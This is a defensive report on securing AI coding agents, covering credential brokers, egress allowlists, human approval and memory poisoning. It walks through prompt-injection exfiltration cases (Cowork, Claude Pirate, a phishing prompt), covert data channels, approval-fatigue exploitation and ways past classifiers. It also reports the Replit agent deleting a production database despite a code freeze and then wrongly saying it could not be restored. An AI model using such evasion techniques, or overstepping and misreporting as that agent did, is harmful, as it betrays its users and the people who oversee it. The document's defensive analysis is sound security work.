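In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately made the agents' dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login (METR, 2026). An AI tool had written most of the dashboard's code, and a flaw in that code silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone who found the dashboard could use it.

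An attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered sites for words connected with agents. The attacker asked an agent for its model provider key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to keep access to the server, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The provider had given METR the credits for free, and METR believes no sensitive information was accessed.

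Keeping the key out of the model's context would probably not have stopped this attacker, who could have told the agent to print it. A broker on a different server would have kept the key safe, although the attacker could still have spent credits through the broker. A broker on the same server might have failed, depending on what the SSH key gave access to.

If the key had been a token that expired after an hour, its theft would have cost about $1,190, the hourly average of $600,000 spent over 21 days. This assumes that the thief spent at a constant rate and stole only one token, as soon as it was issued. A thief in a hurry might well spend faster, up to the maximum rate the provider allows.

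The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker gets only one token. An attacker who still controls the agent can collect each new token as it arrives, and 504 consecutive one-hour tokens would have covered the whole three weeks. METR's attacker had lasting access to the server and might have been able to do this. A short lifetime helps once the attacker loses access to the source of new tokens. If that had happened after four days, one-hour tokens would have limited the loss to about $115,000 at the same rate, whereas a copied permanent key would have kept working.

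### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the bill however many tokens an attacker collects. With a cap of $1,000 a day, three weeks of abuse would have cost at most $21,000. METR could not set a cap because keys of this kind had no spending limits at the time, and free credits left no natural ceiling. Its staff also overlooked the abuse for a while because usage from legitimate evaluations is large and irregular. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but alerts are weaker than caps because somebody has to notice them and act.

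A spending cap low enough to limit losses could also interrupt a large evaluation, so METR's choice is difficult. The choice is simpler for small users. The consultancy KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month. Attackers stole its Google Cloud key and ran up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. At that average rate, a cap of ten times the usual monthly bill would have stopped them in a little over an hour.

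The provider or a broker has to enforce the spending cap, because a compromised agent could ignore a limit in its own instructions. The period the cap covers also matters. GitHub lets users set a budget for each agent run, but an attacker who can start many runs gets a new budget with each one. A cap also doesn't prevent other harms, such as data theft, since copying an entire customer database may cost only a few cents.

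### An identity for the agent

An agent with short-lived tokens must prove that it should receive each new one. If it does so with a permanent password, an attacker can steal the password instead. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a running program from facts about it. In SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a trusted service checks facts such as which machine the program runs on, which account it runs under and which container image it runs from. The service then issues a short-lived identity document and automatically replaces it before it expires.

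An agent that has its own identity can act for a user without posing as the user. In OAuth token exchange, the agent presents the user's token and proof of its own identity to a token service. The service returns a new token that can name both the user whose authority it carries and the agent using it. A cloud provider could then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the user, and the user could cut off the agent without losing their own access.

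Each delegation should only reduce authority. The Permit.io post recommends giving an agent only those of its user's permissions that its task requires, and only for a limited time. If the main agent may read and write one repository for an hour, it might give a sub-agent permission to read that repository for ten minutes. Token exchange can narrow a token in this way but does not have to.

Macaroons, a type of token, build the narrowing into the mathematics. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a signature. The service starts from a secret key k, and each restriction turns the old signature into a new one:

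s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first restriction)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second restriction)

HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An agent that holds s₁ can add a restriction, compute s₂ and pass the result to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can add more restrictions, but it cannot remove the agent's restriction because it cannot recover s₁. The service knows the key k, so it can check the token by recomputing the whole chain.

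### A broker for delegated authority

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked nine identity and delegation standards against eight requirements, including narrowing, binding, short lifetimes, revocation and enforcement outside the model. No standard met all eight, so they built a broker that combines several of the standards in about 160 lines of Python.

Each agent has an identity in the style of SPIFFE. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, works only for the receiving agent and expires soon. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and what its restrictions allow. The broker then logs the chain of delegation.

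Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker completely controls a model's output, so they tested the broker with scripts in place of a live model. They compared it with a set-up in which all agents share one broad token and the model decides what is permitted. Four kinds of attack (misuse of legitimate authority, theft of a token, escalation of privileges and takeover of a sub-agent) all succeeded against the shared token and failed against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. It took about 2.6 microseconds to make each decision.

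They then generated 2,000 random delegations in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the simulation. It shows that the broker enforced the permissions it was given, but not that anyone could specify a real coding task so narrowly in advance. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible, so the forged-token test mainly checks that the code rejects malformed tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They have not released the broker's code or connected it to an existing agent framework.

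In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token, as expected. An attacker who steers the agent by prompt injection can already use the token under that identity without stealing anything, so only the token's scope and any cap on its use limit the damage.

Developers mostly have to add such controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found none of the eight in the default settings of three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP's authorisation rules do restrict each token to one server, but they do not require an agent to narrow permissions when it delegates to another. A study that Dantuluri and Sundi cite examined 7,973 remote MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication.

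### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST released the paper on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an entry in the Identiverse conference programme.

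The project has not yet produced a standard. Its web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes it as a potential project and now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and it reviews new feedback as it arrives. It has not decided whether to build a demonstration or produce something else, and a draft project description is still to come.

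The blog post on agent identity, which draws on those comments, recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. It treats SPIFFE and OAuth as the starting point for companies. It expresses less confidence about consumers, because a bank or shop may be unable to tell an agent from a customer who has shared a password with it, and work on credentials for personal agents is at an early stage. The post also warns against running an agent as on the example laptop, under the developer's own account, where it finds long-lived keys in local files.

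## Outbound connections and data theft

A broker can keep a key away from an agent, but not the private code, mail or customer records that the agent has to read for its work. An attacker who controls the agent can steal anything it reads if the agent has a way to send data out.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that expose a user to data theft when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the attacker has nothing worth stealing, no way to tell the agent what to take, or no way to receive the data. The agent on the example laptop has all three, because it holds a production key, reads web pages and can contact any address.

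The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest of these to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data if it can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner sees that text when the request arrives. If an agent puts a customer's name in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the name as soon as the chat window loads the image.

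Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT and Slack, that had proved vulnerable to such thefts by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. This is sensible because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text isn't much use. But users who combine connectors themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and even one connector can make theft possible. GitHub's own connector could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

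### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in one session should not work unsupervised. Meta requires approval from a person or another reliable check, and a new session must start with an empty context window. The rule is modeled on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which limits browser code to at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

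The main differences from the trifecta are that B includes sensitive systems as well as data, and C includes changing things as well as sending them. The table applies both rules to an agent that only reads, an agent that only destroys, and a variant of each.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private files and strangers' mail, and shows its user plain text | Two of three | Two of three (A and B) |
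| The same agent with a tool for fetching any web page | All three | All three |
| Reads strangers' requests and can delete production backups, but cannot read them or contact anyone | One of three | All three |
| The same agent, able to delete only disposable test files | One of three | Two of three (A and C) |

Every time the second agent fetches a web page, it sends a request that can carry data, though people may well call the agent read-only because fetching a page changes nothing. Requiring approval for outgoing messages would not be enough to make the agent safe. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that approving the sending step does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

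The trifecta does not cover the agent that can delete backups, because nobody can use that agent to steal anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that his rule covers only theft and praises Meta's for including changes of state. He objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", although an agent with those two properties can still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B cannot change anything important. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

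Ayzenberg's reading gives the right answer for the backups, but it leaves the designer to decide which systems matter, and that is easy to get wrong. For example, a project folder may look unimportant, but an editor outside the sandbox may run a file from it. Neither rule covers an agent that destroys something by mistake, and Meta says its rule doesn't address agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

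### How egress control works

Egress control limits the outbound connections a program can open. Suppose the developer sets it up on the example laptop, and a compromised agent then tries to send the cloud key to a stranger's server.

The developer starts with default deny, meaning the sandbox refuses every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. This policy must also cover domain name lookups, because an attacker who runs the server that answers them can read data hidden in the names. The developer then opens one route out, to a proxy, a separate program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. In Commey's design, the broker acts as the proxy, and even the agent's requests to its own model must go through it.

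The proxy compares each destination with an egress allowlist, which might contain the code-hosting site, a package registry and the model provider. The stranger's server is not on the list, so the request fails. Commey's entries specify a port (a numbered entrance to a machine) as well as the machine's name, so that permission to use a public service does not give access to an administrative service on the same machine. A permitted site can reply with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address. The broker checks each new address and follows the redirect only if the agent could have visited it without approval. When Commey removed these checks, attacks through a second port and through a redirect succeeded.

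If the attacker chooses a permitted destination, the proxy must inspect the request itself. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it first, which works only if the programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real site's. McKerchar warns that this can be expensive and that network controls fail in ways that are hard to debug. The proxy then looks for text that matches a known key format or is random enough to be a key. Commey's broker searches the address and the headers (the technical lines that accompany a request) as well as the body, because any of them can contain a stolen key.

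McKerchar also suggests a more precise check, in which the proxy keeps a hash of each secret, records the first service the secret is sent to and blocks it from going anywhere else. Nobody has to list each secret's permitted service by hand, but the method assumes that the first use was legitimate.

The proxy can also limit how much the agent uploads. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need 300 days to take a 3-gigabyte customer database. The limit would not protect the cloud key, which may be only 40 characters long.

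### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a prompt in an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, and the employee launched it in Claude Code. The prompt was mostly routine setup instructions, but it also told Claude to encode the contents of a cloud credentials file and send them out. Claude stole the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

The result measures how reliably one prompt worked on the model of the time. With 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The result does not measure how many employees would have pasted the prompt. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

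The hostile text came from a trusted user, so a designer who treated all the user's prompts as trustworthy would have counted only two of Meta's three properties. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. A search for known key formats would probably have missed the credentials because Claude encoded them, but an allowlist of addresses would have blocked the request regardless of its contents.

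The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it in the company's chat system for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. They added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The Cowork file leak

Cowork already had an allowlist, but files still left through a site it permitted. The flaw predated Cowork. *Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes how he found it in October 2025 in the feature that lets Claude run code in claude.ai. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that network access was on by default on some plans. The default setting permitted a short list of sites, mostly sources of software packages, and the first entry was Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude.

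The API has a function for uploading files, and uploads go to the account whose key is in the request. Rehberger planted instructions and a key to his own account in a document. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. At first, Claude often treated the key in the text as suspicious and refused, but Rehberger found a wording that worked.

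He reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour, then confirmed on 30 October that it should not have closed it.

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 with the same route still open. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use it to steal files. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file from the internet that is supposed to help Claude analyse them. The file contains instructions in tiny white type. Claude follows them and uploads the largest document it can find, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork does not ask for approval at any point.

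PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of companies' AI suppliers, gives no success rates, so its demonstration shows only that the attack was possible. The attack worked on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and a variant with a different document worked on Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injection.

### What an allowed domain permits

Cowork's proxy checked only where a request was going, because Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Anthropic now describes the list as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. When Anthropic let Cowork contact the API to get the model's answers, it also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account. OpenAI gives similar advice about connectors and adds that an update can give a read-only connector write access.

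On the example laptop, the allowlist has to include the code-hosting site. Anyone can open an account there, so a hostile web page could supply a token for the attacker's account and have the agent push private code to that account. Embrace The Red suggests that other sites on Claude's default list may allow similar thefts. Whoever writes an allowlist therefore has to check whether each domain would let a stranger with an account there receive data.

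Rehberger had proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's fix for Cowork does much the same. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the API and allows only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. A file uploaded with this token goes to the user's own account, where the attacker cannot read it. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch something on the agent's behalf.

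Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to bypass the proxy. The fix also helps only when the attacker needs a separate account to receive the data. If the user's own account can publish data, as in the GitHub attack that copied a private file into a public comment, the proxy also has to restrict what the agent does with that account.

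### Data hidden in permitted traffic

Inspection finds secrets only in the forms it is designed to recognize, which is why Commey's broker let through a key that an attack had encoded or split. An agent can even send a secret without writing it anywhere, through its choice of which pages to fetch. Suppose it may fetch any of 1,024 pages on a site whose request log the attacker can read. Each fetch conveys 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. A 40-character key with 64 possible characters in each position contains 240 bits, so 24 ordinary-looking fetches are enough to send it.

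Meta describes a travel assistant that may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources. The agent cannot compose an address that contains stolen data, but it can still leak data through its choice of pages. At 10 bits per fetch, leaking the 3-gigabyte database would take 2.4 billion fetches. Tight egress control can therefore protect a large database quite well. A key is small enough to leak in far fewer fetches, so it is safe only if it never enters the sandbox.

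For research on the open web, the way out has to stay open, so the agent must do without private data.

### Splitting the job between a reader and an actor

One solution is to use two agents, a reader that can browse freely but has no secrets and an actor that has the secrets but can't access the open internet. In Meta's version of the reader, the browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request. Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-model pattern, the reader has tools and may be thoroughly compromised, but it holds little that an attacker could steal.

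For example, the developer might want to update a library to the release that fixes a certain bug. The reader searches the web and returns a release number. The actor, which can reach only the repository and the code-hosting site, changes the project's settings and pushes the result. A hostile page can make the reader return the wrong number, such as one for a release with a known flaw, but it can't pass an instruction to the actor because the harness accepts only digits and dots from the reader.

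The protection is much weaker if the reader returns ordinary prose, because a summary can carry a page's hostile instructions into the actor's context. Anthropic therefore describes sub-agents that return structured facts instead of raw text.

Questions to the reader need the same care. If the actor can write them freely, a compromised actor can put a secret in a question and have the reader send it out. Willison describes a similar attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A hostile integration guide made the agent collect credentials and code, then send them out by having a browser sub-agent visit the attacker's site. It is safer for the user to write the questions, or for the actor to write them before reading any outside text.

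Meta also allows a single agent to do the two jobs in sequence. The agent first browses without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connections before it opens internal systems. The hostile text may still be in its context and could lead it to destroy data, so it should not be able to change those systems either. This works for a task that ends in a report to the user, but not for one that has to push changes at the end.

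For coding, the main drawback of the split is that it interrupts the work. A developer's agent often runs a test, searches the web for the error message, tries a fix and gets a new error. Each search has to pass between the two agents, and somebody has to remove any private details from the error message first. Somebody also has to decide the format of the answers in advance, and a format with only a few fields can't hold a long upgrade guide.

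In Meta's example, an internal coding agent avoids the split by reading only material from authors the organisation trusts. It keeps its production access, and a person reviews anything the filter has wrongly blocked. On the example laptop, this restriction would rule out strangers' bug reports and the documentation of most outside packages. Meta gives no figures for how much work any of these designs prevents. For the laptop, a split seems worthwhile for short factual lookups, while the developer could read the long guides and tell the agent what to change.

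## Human approval and actions that cannot be undone

Even with a narrow token and a strict sandbox, an agent is still allowed to take some dangerous actions, such as pushing code, because its job requires them. The usual safeguard is to ask a person first. But a compromised agent can mislead that person, because it writes much of what they read.

Suppose an attacker controls the agent on the example laptop and wants to push a hidden flaw to the repository that feeds the deployment pipeline. The agent can describe the change as a fix for a failing test, hide the malicious lines in a long list of edits, and wait until the developer has approved a dozen harmless pushes before requesting approval for it.

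Commey's broker deals with part of this by showing the reviewer both the agent's stated reason and the operation the broker has worked out itself. Only the operation affects what the approval permits. The design does not cover a reviewer who believes a persuasive description, however. An approval therefore adds protection only if trusted software describes the action and the person reads that description.

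### Approval fatigue

The person asked to approve an action often does not read the request. Anthropic's telemetry showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command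 appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, so an attacker who controls the agent could make approval more likely by sending 50 harmless requests first.

The testers had none of their own production systems at risk, so a working developer might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing prompts with an automatic check. The true rate would still have to be several times higher than the measured one before anyone could rely on it.

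One remedy is to ask for approval less often, and the Claude Code sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Users also reduce prompts themselves by turning on automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by the 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Interrupting works reasonably well on an agent that drifts slowly off course, but a compromised agent can send a key away in one request before anyone interrupts it.

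People seem to engage more with whole plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections presumably concern quality and not safety.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic's auto mode now leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each action in the user's place. New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in this mode in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

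Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the agent's actions. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for its actions, and withholds tool outputs because hostile text usually arrives in them.

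The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of missed "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, from 6.6% to 17%. Later tests gave quite different miss rates. The highest comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of deliberately ambiguous requests, whose detailed figures appear in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

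| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | not given | Anthropic |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | not given | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | not given | Anthropic |
| 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |

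The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81.0% includes file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the actions it did check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent, which helps to explain why ambiguous requests are so hard. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting a branch's history.

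Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would stop few additional commands. Of the 116 planted commands that the classifier let through, the testers caught six, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based injection defences because they are non-deterministic, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. The miss rates support his preference for any action that must never happen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, which makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for the reviewer to be alert.

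### What makes an approval sound

A sound approval names the actual object, covers one execution, expires, and comes through a channel that the agent cannot operate.

In an early version of Commey's system, an agent could stage a typo fix for a commit, wait for the reviewer to approve it, and then stage a backdoor. The approved commit would then include the backdoor. Commey fixed this by tying the approval to the exact state of the repository. Limiting an approval to one execution also matters, because otherwise a developer who agrees to one push has agreed to every later push with the same wording.

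An expiry time on an approval leaves less opportunity for circumstances to change after the decision. Requests for approval also need a time limit. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that refuses any request the user has not answered within 300 seconds. The system also limits how many requests reach the user, so that an attacker cannot wear the user down.

It is easy to build an approval channel that the agent itself can operate. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent, the agent could edit the file that stored approvals and approve its own commit. A dialog on the laptop's screen has the same weakness if the agent can type into the terminal or control the mouse.

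A passkey on a phone avoids this. A passkey is a private cryptographic key that a device uses only after its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. The broker sends the operation to the phone, the owner confirms it, and the phone returns a signature over a hash of the operation. The agent cannot produce that signature. An ordinary passkey prompt names only the site requesting the login, so the broker also needs its own screen on the phone to show what the owner is approving. Many passkeys synchronise to their owner's other devices, so this one should exist only on the phone.

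Fokou's system sends each approval request to all the user's connected channels and accepts the first answer. Anyone who copies this design should leave out any channel the agent can use, such as a chat account it can post from.

### When an approved command does something else

Even when a user approves an exact command, it can have effects the user did not intend. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a repository with a hook that adds every changed file to each commit. The user had approved one literal commit command, and Claude Code ran it. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included private notes the user had not meant to commit, although nobody had given the agent hostile instructions. Wang built the repository to make this possible, so the 45% rate is not an estimate of how often it happens elsewhere.

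Wang then designed a token that ties an approval to seven fields: the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. It stopped a sub-agent from using the main agent's approval, but would have blocked only one of the nine unwanted commits. In the other eight, every field matched, and the harm came from a program that the approved command started.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, avoid this by running the command before approval. Their system, Caper, saves the state of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model refuses approval, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

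In one test, the user asked for a database migration (a change to the database's structure), but the project's own migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly destroys a file, along with a harmless version of each. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without approval, in 62.7% with auto mode and in 7.8% with Caper. The auto mode runs used another company's models, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, while the same approver without Caper's report blocked 61.8%. On another group's benchmark, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%.

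Neither benchmark included a tool that tries to detect the trial run and act harmlessly during it, as an attacker's tool might. Caper also cannot rehearse actions on outside services, because restoring a container does not recall an email or bring back a remote database. The worst actions available on the example laptop involve such services.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted his production database even though he had ordered a code freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post and called it unacceptable.

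Lemkin's ban was only text in the context window, and the agent's database connection had permission to make the change, so the change went through. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it did not have to escape from anything. An attacker in control of the agent could have made the same change using only that connection.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and it worked. People deciding which actions are reversible should therefore not rely on the agent's answer. Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases, which removes the permission instead of relying on the agent to obey a ban.

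Anthropic describes a later internal near miss. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### Reversibility classes

A person who can check only a few actions carefully should check the ones that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's preprint *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) sorts actions into five classes.

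| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
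| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the result | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The classes don't account for severity, so an action in R2 may still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

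The table below applies the classes to five actions on the example laptop.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the working copy | R1 | The harness can save the old version first, provided no other program runs the new one |
| Push to the current repository | R2 | Colleagues may have copied the change, but another commit can reverse it |
| Delete the customer database | R3 | Someone has to restore it from the backups, and the service is down until then |
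| Push to the repository with the pipeline | R4 | The pipeline installs the code, which could publish customer data |
| Send the cloud key to an outside address | R4 | Revoking the key limits its use but does not undo the disclosure |

A push to the pipeline's repository might belong in a lower class if the agent were not compromised, but anyone who assumes compromise has to consider the worst code that the agent could push. The database deletion is rated R3 on the assumption that the developer has given the agent a key that does not open the backups. The key now on the laptop does open them, so with that key the deletion belongs in R4.

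Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. The labels are drafts that they wrote with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings from this review matched the registry and 67 were higher, so the classes are evidently hard to apply.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a gate based on the classes would have asked for approval. It would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. The gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895, so it would not reduce approval fatigue. A rule limited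 to high-severity actions would have asked 1,087 times but paused only nine of the attack actions. They state that their evidence does not establish that the system reduces harm in production.

Their gate prompts for approval of R2 actions by default. Because Anthropic's testers caught so little after 50 prompts, the laptop's developer would probably do better to let the agent push freely to the current repository and require confirmation on the phone only for pushes to the pipeline's repository and uses of the production key.

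## Poisoned memory and configuration files

Sandboxes, brokers and approvals limit what a compromised agent can do during a session. But an attacker can also use the session to change something that later sessions load, such as the memory file on the example laptop. The compromise then outlasts the session, which is called persistence. Closing the program, the obvious response to a misbehaving agent, no longer ends the compromise.

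### How long a compromise lasts

The simplest injection lasts only as long as the context window that holds it. If the laptop's agent reads a hostile web page and the developer then starts a new session, the harness assembles a context without the page. Any key stolen in the meantime still works, but the agent serves its user again. If the developer instead resumes the old session, the harness reloads the hostile text with the rest of the conversation.

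A poisoned memory entry re-enters the agent's context whenever the harness retrieves it. An altered instruction or configuration file is usually worse, because the harness loads it every time it runs and may execute commands from it without going through the model. Other agents that read the same memory store or repository can also receive the attacker's text.

| Where the attacker's text or code is | What it affects | What ends it |
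|---|---|---|
| The context window | The current session | Starting a new session with an empty context |
| A memory entry | Later sessions that retrieve the entry | Deleting the entry and everything the agent derived from it |
| An instruction or configuration file | Every session that loads the file | Restoring the file and removing any program that rewrites it |
| A store or repository that other agents read | Those agents and whatever they write | Cleaning every copy before any of the agents runs again |

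A hostile README that the agent reads at the start of every task is a borderline case. The agent stores nothing, so each session is strictly a new compromise, but the agent keeps misbehaving until someone removes the text. If such a README does lead the agent to store a poisoned memory, and the developer deletes the memory but leaves the README, the agent may well store the same memory again.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on agents that save records of successful tasks in a shared store and imitate them later. The attacker supplies documentation that contains code. When an agent runs the code, the code fills the store with fake successes that include unsafe steps, such as skipping tests. Every later user of the store gets these records until somebody purges them. The attack requires an agent that runs code from documentation and doesn't track where its saved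 records came from.

The spread of poisoned instructions between different models is less well established. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) suggests that one model could store an instruction it never acts on and another could later follow it, but does not demonstrate this.

### From a web page to an action in a later session

Suppose the laptop's agent looks up an error message and reads a page falsely claiming that the developer's team uploads its build logs to a diagnostics site. The claim has to pass through five steps before it does harm, and the developer can set a control at each.

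The first step is reading the page. Having one agent read and another act keeps the page away from the agent that has the memory file. A filter can also scan the page, but this page contains no instruction for it to detect.

The claim then has to be written to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The outside text may contain an instruction to remember something. The harness's standing instructions may direct the model to save whatever seems useful. The harness may condense a long session into memory. Or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only the first needs text that looks like an instruction. The control is a narrow rule about what the agent may save, plus a check on what the model decides to save before it reaches the store. Dash and colleagues say that agents typically have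 no such check.

When an entry is stored, the harness can record its origin and an expiry date where the agent cannot edit them.

A harness may retrieve a poisoned memory entry days after it was saved, when the developer asks for help with a failed build. Some harnesses load every memory at the start of a session. Others search for entries that resemble the request, which gives an attacker a reason to word an entry like a common request. The harness can leave out entries from untrusted origins or show the model where each one came from.

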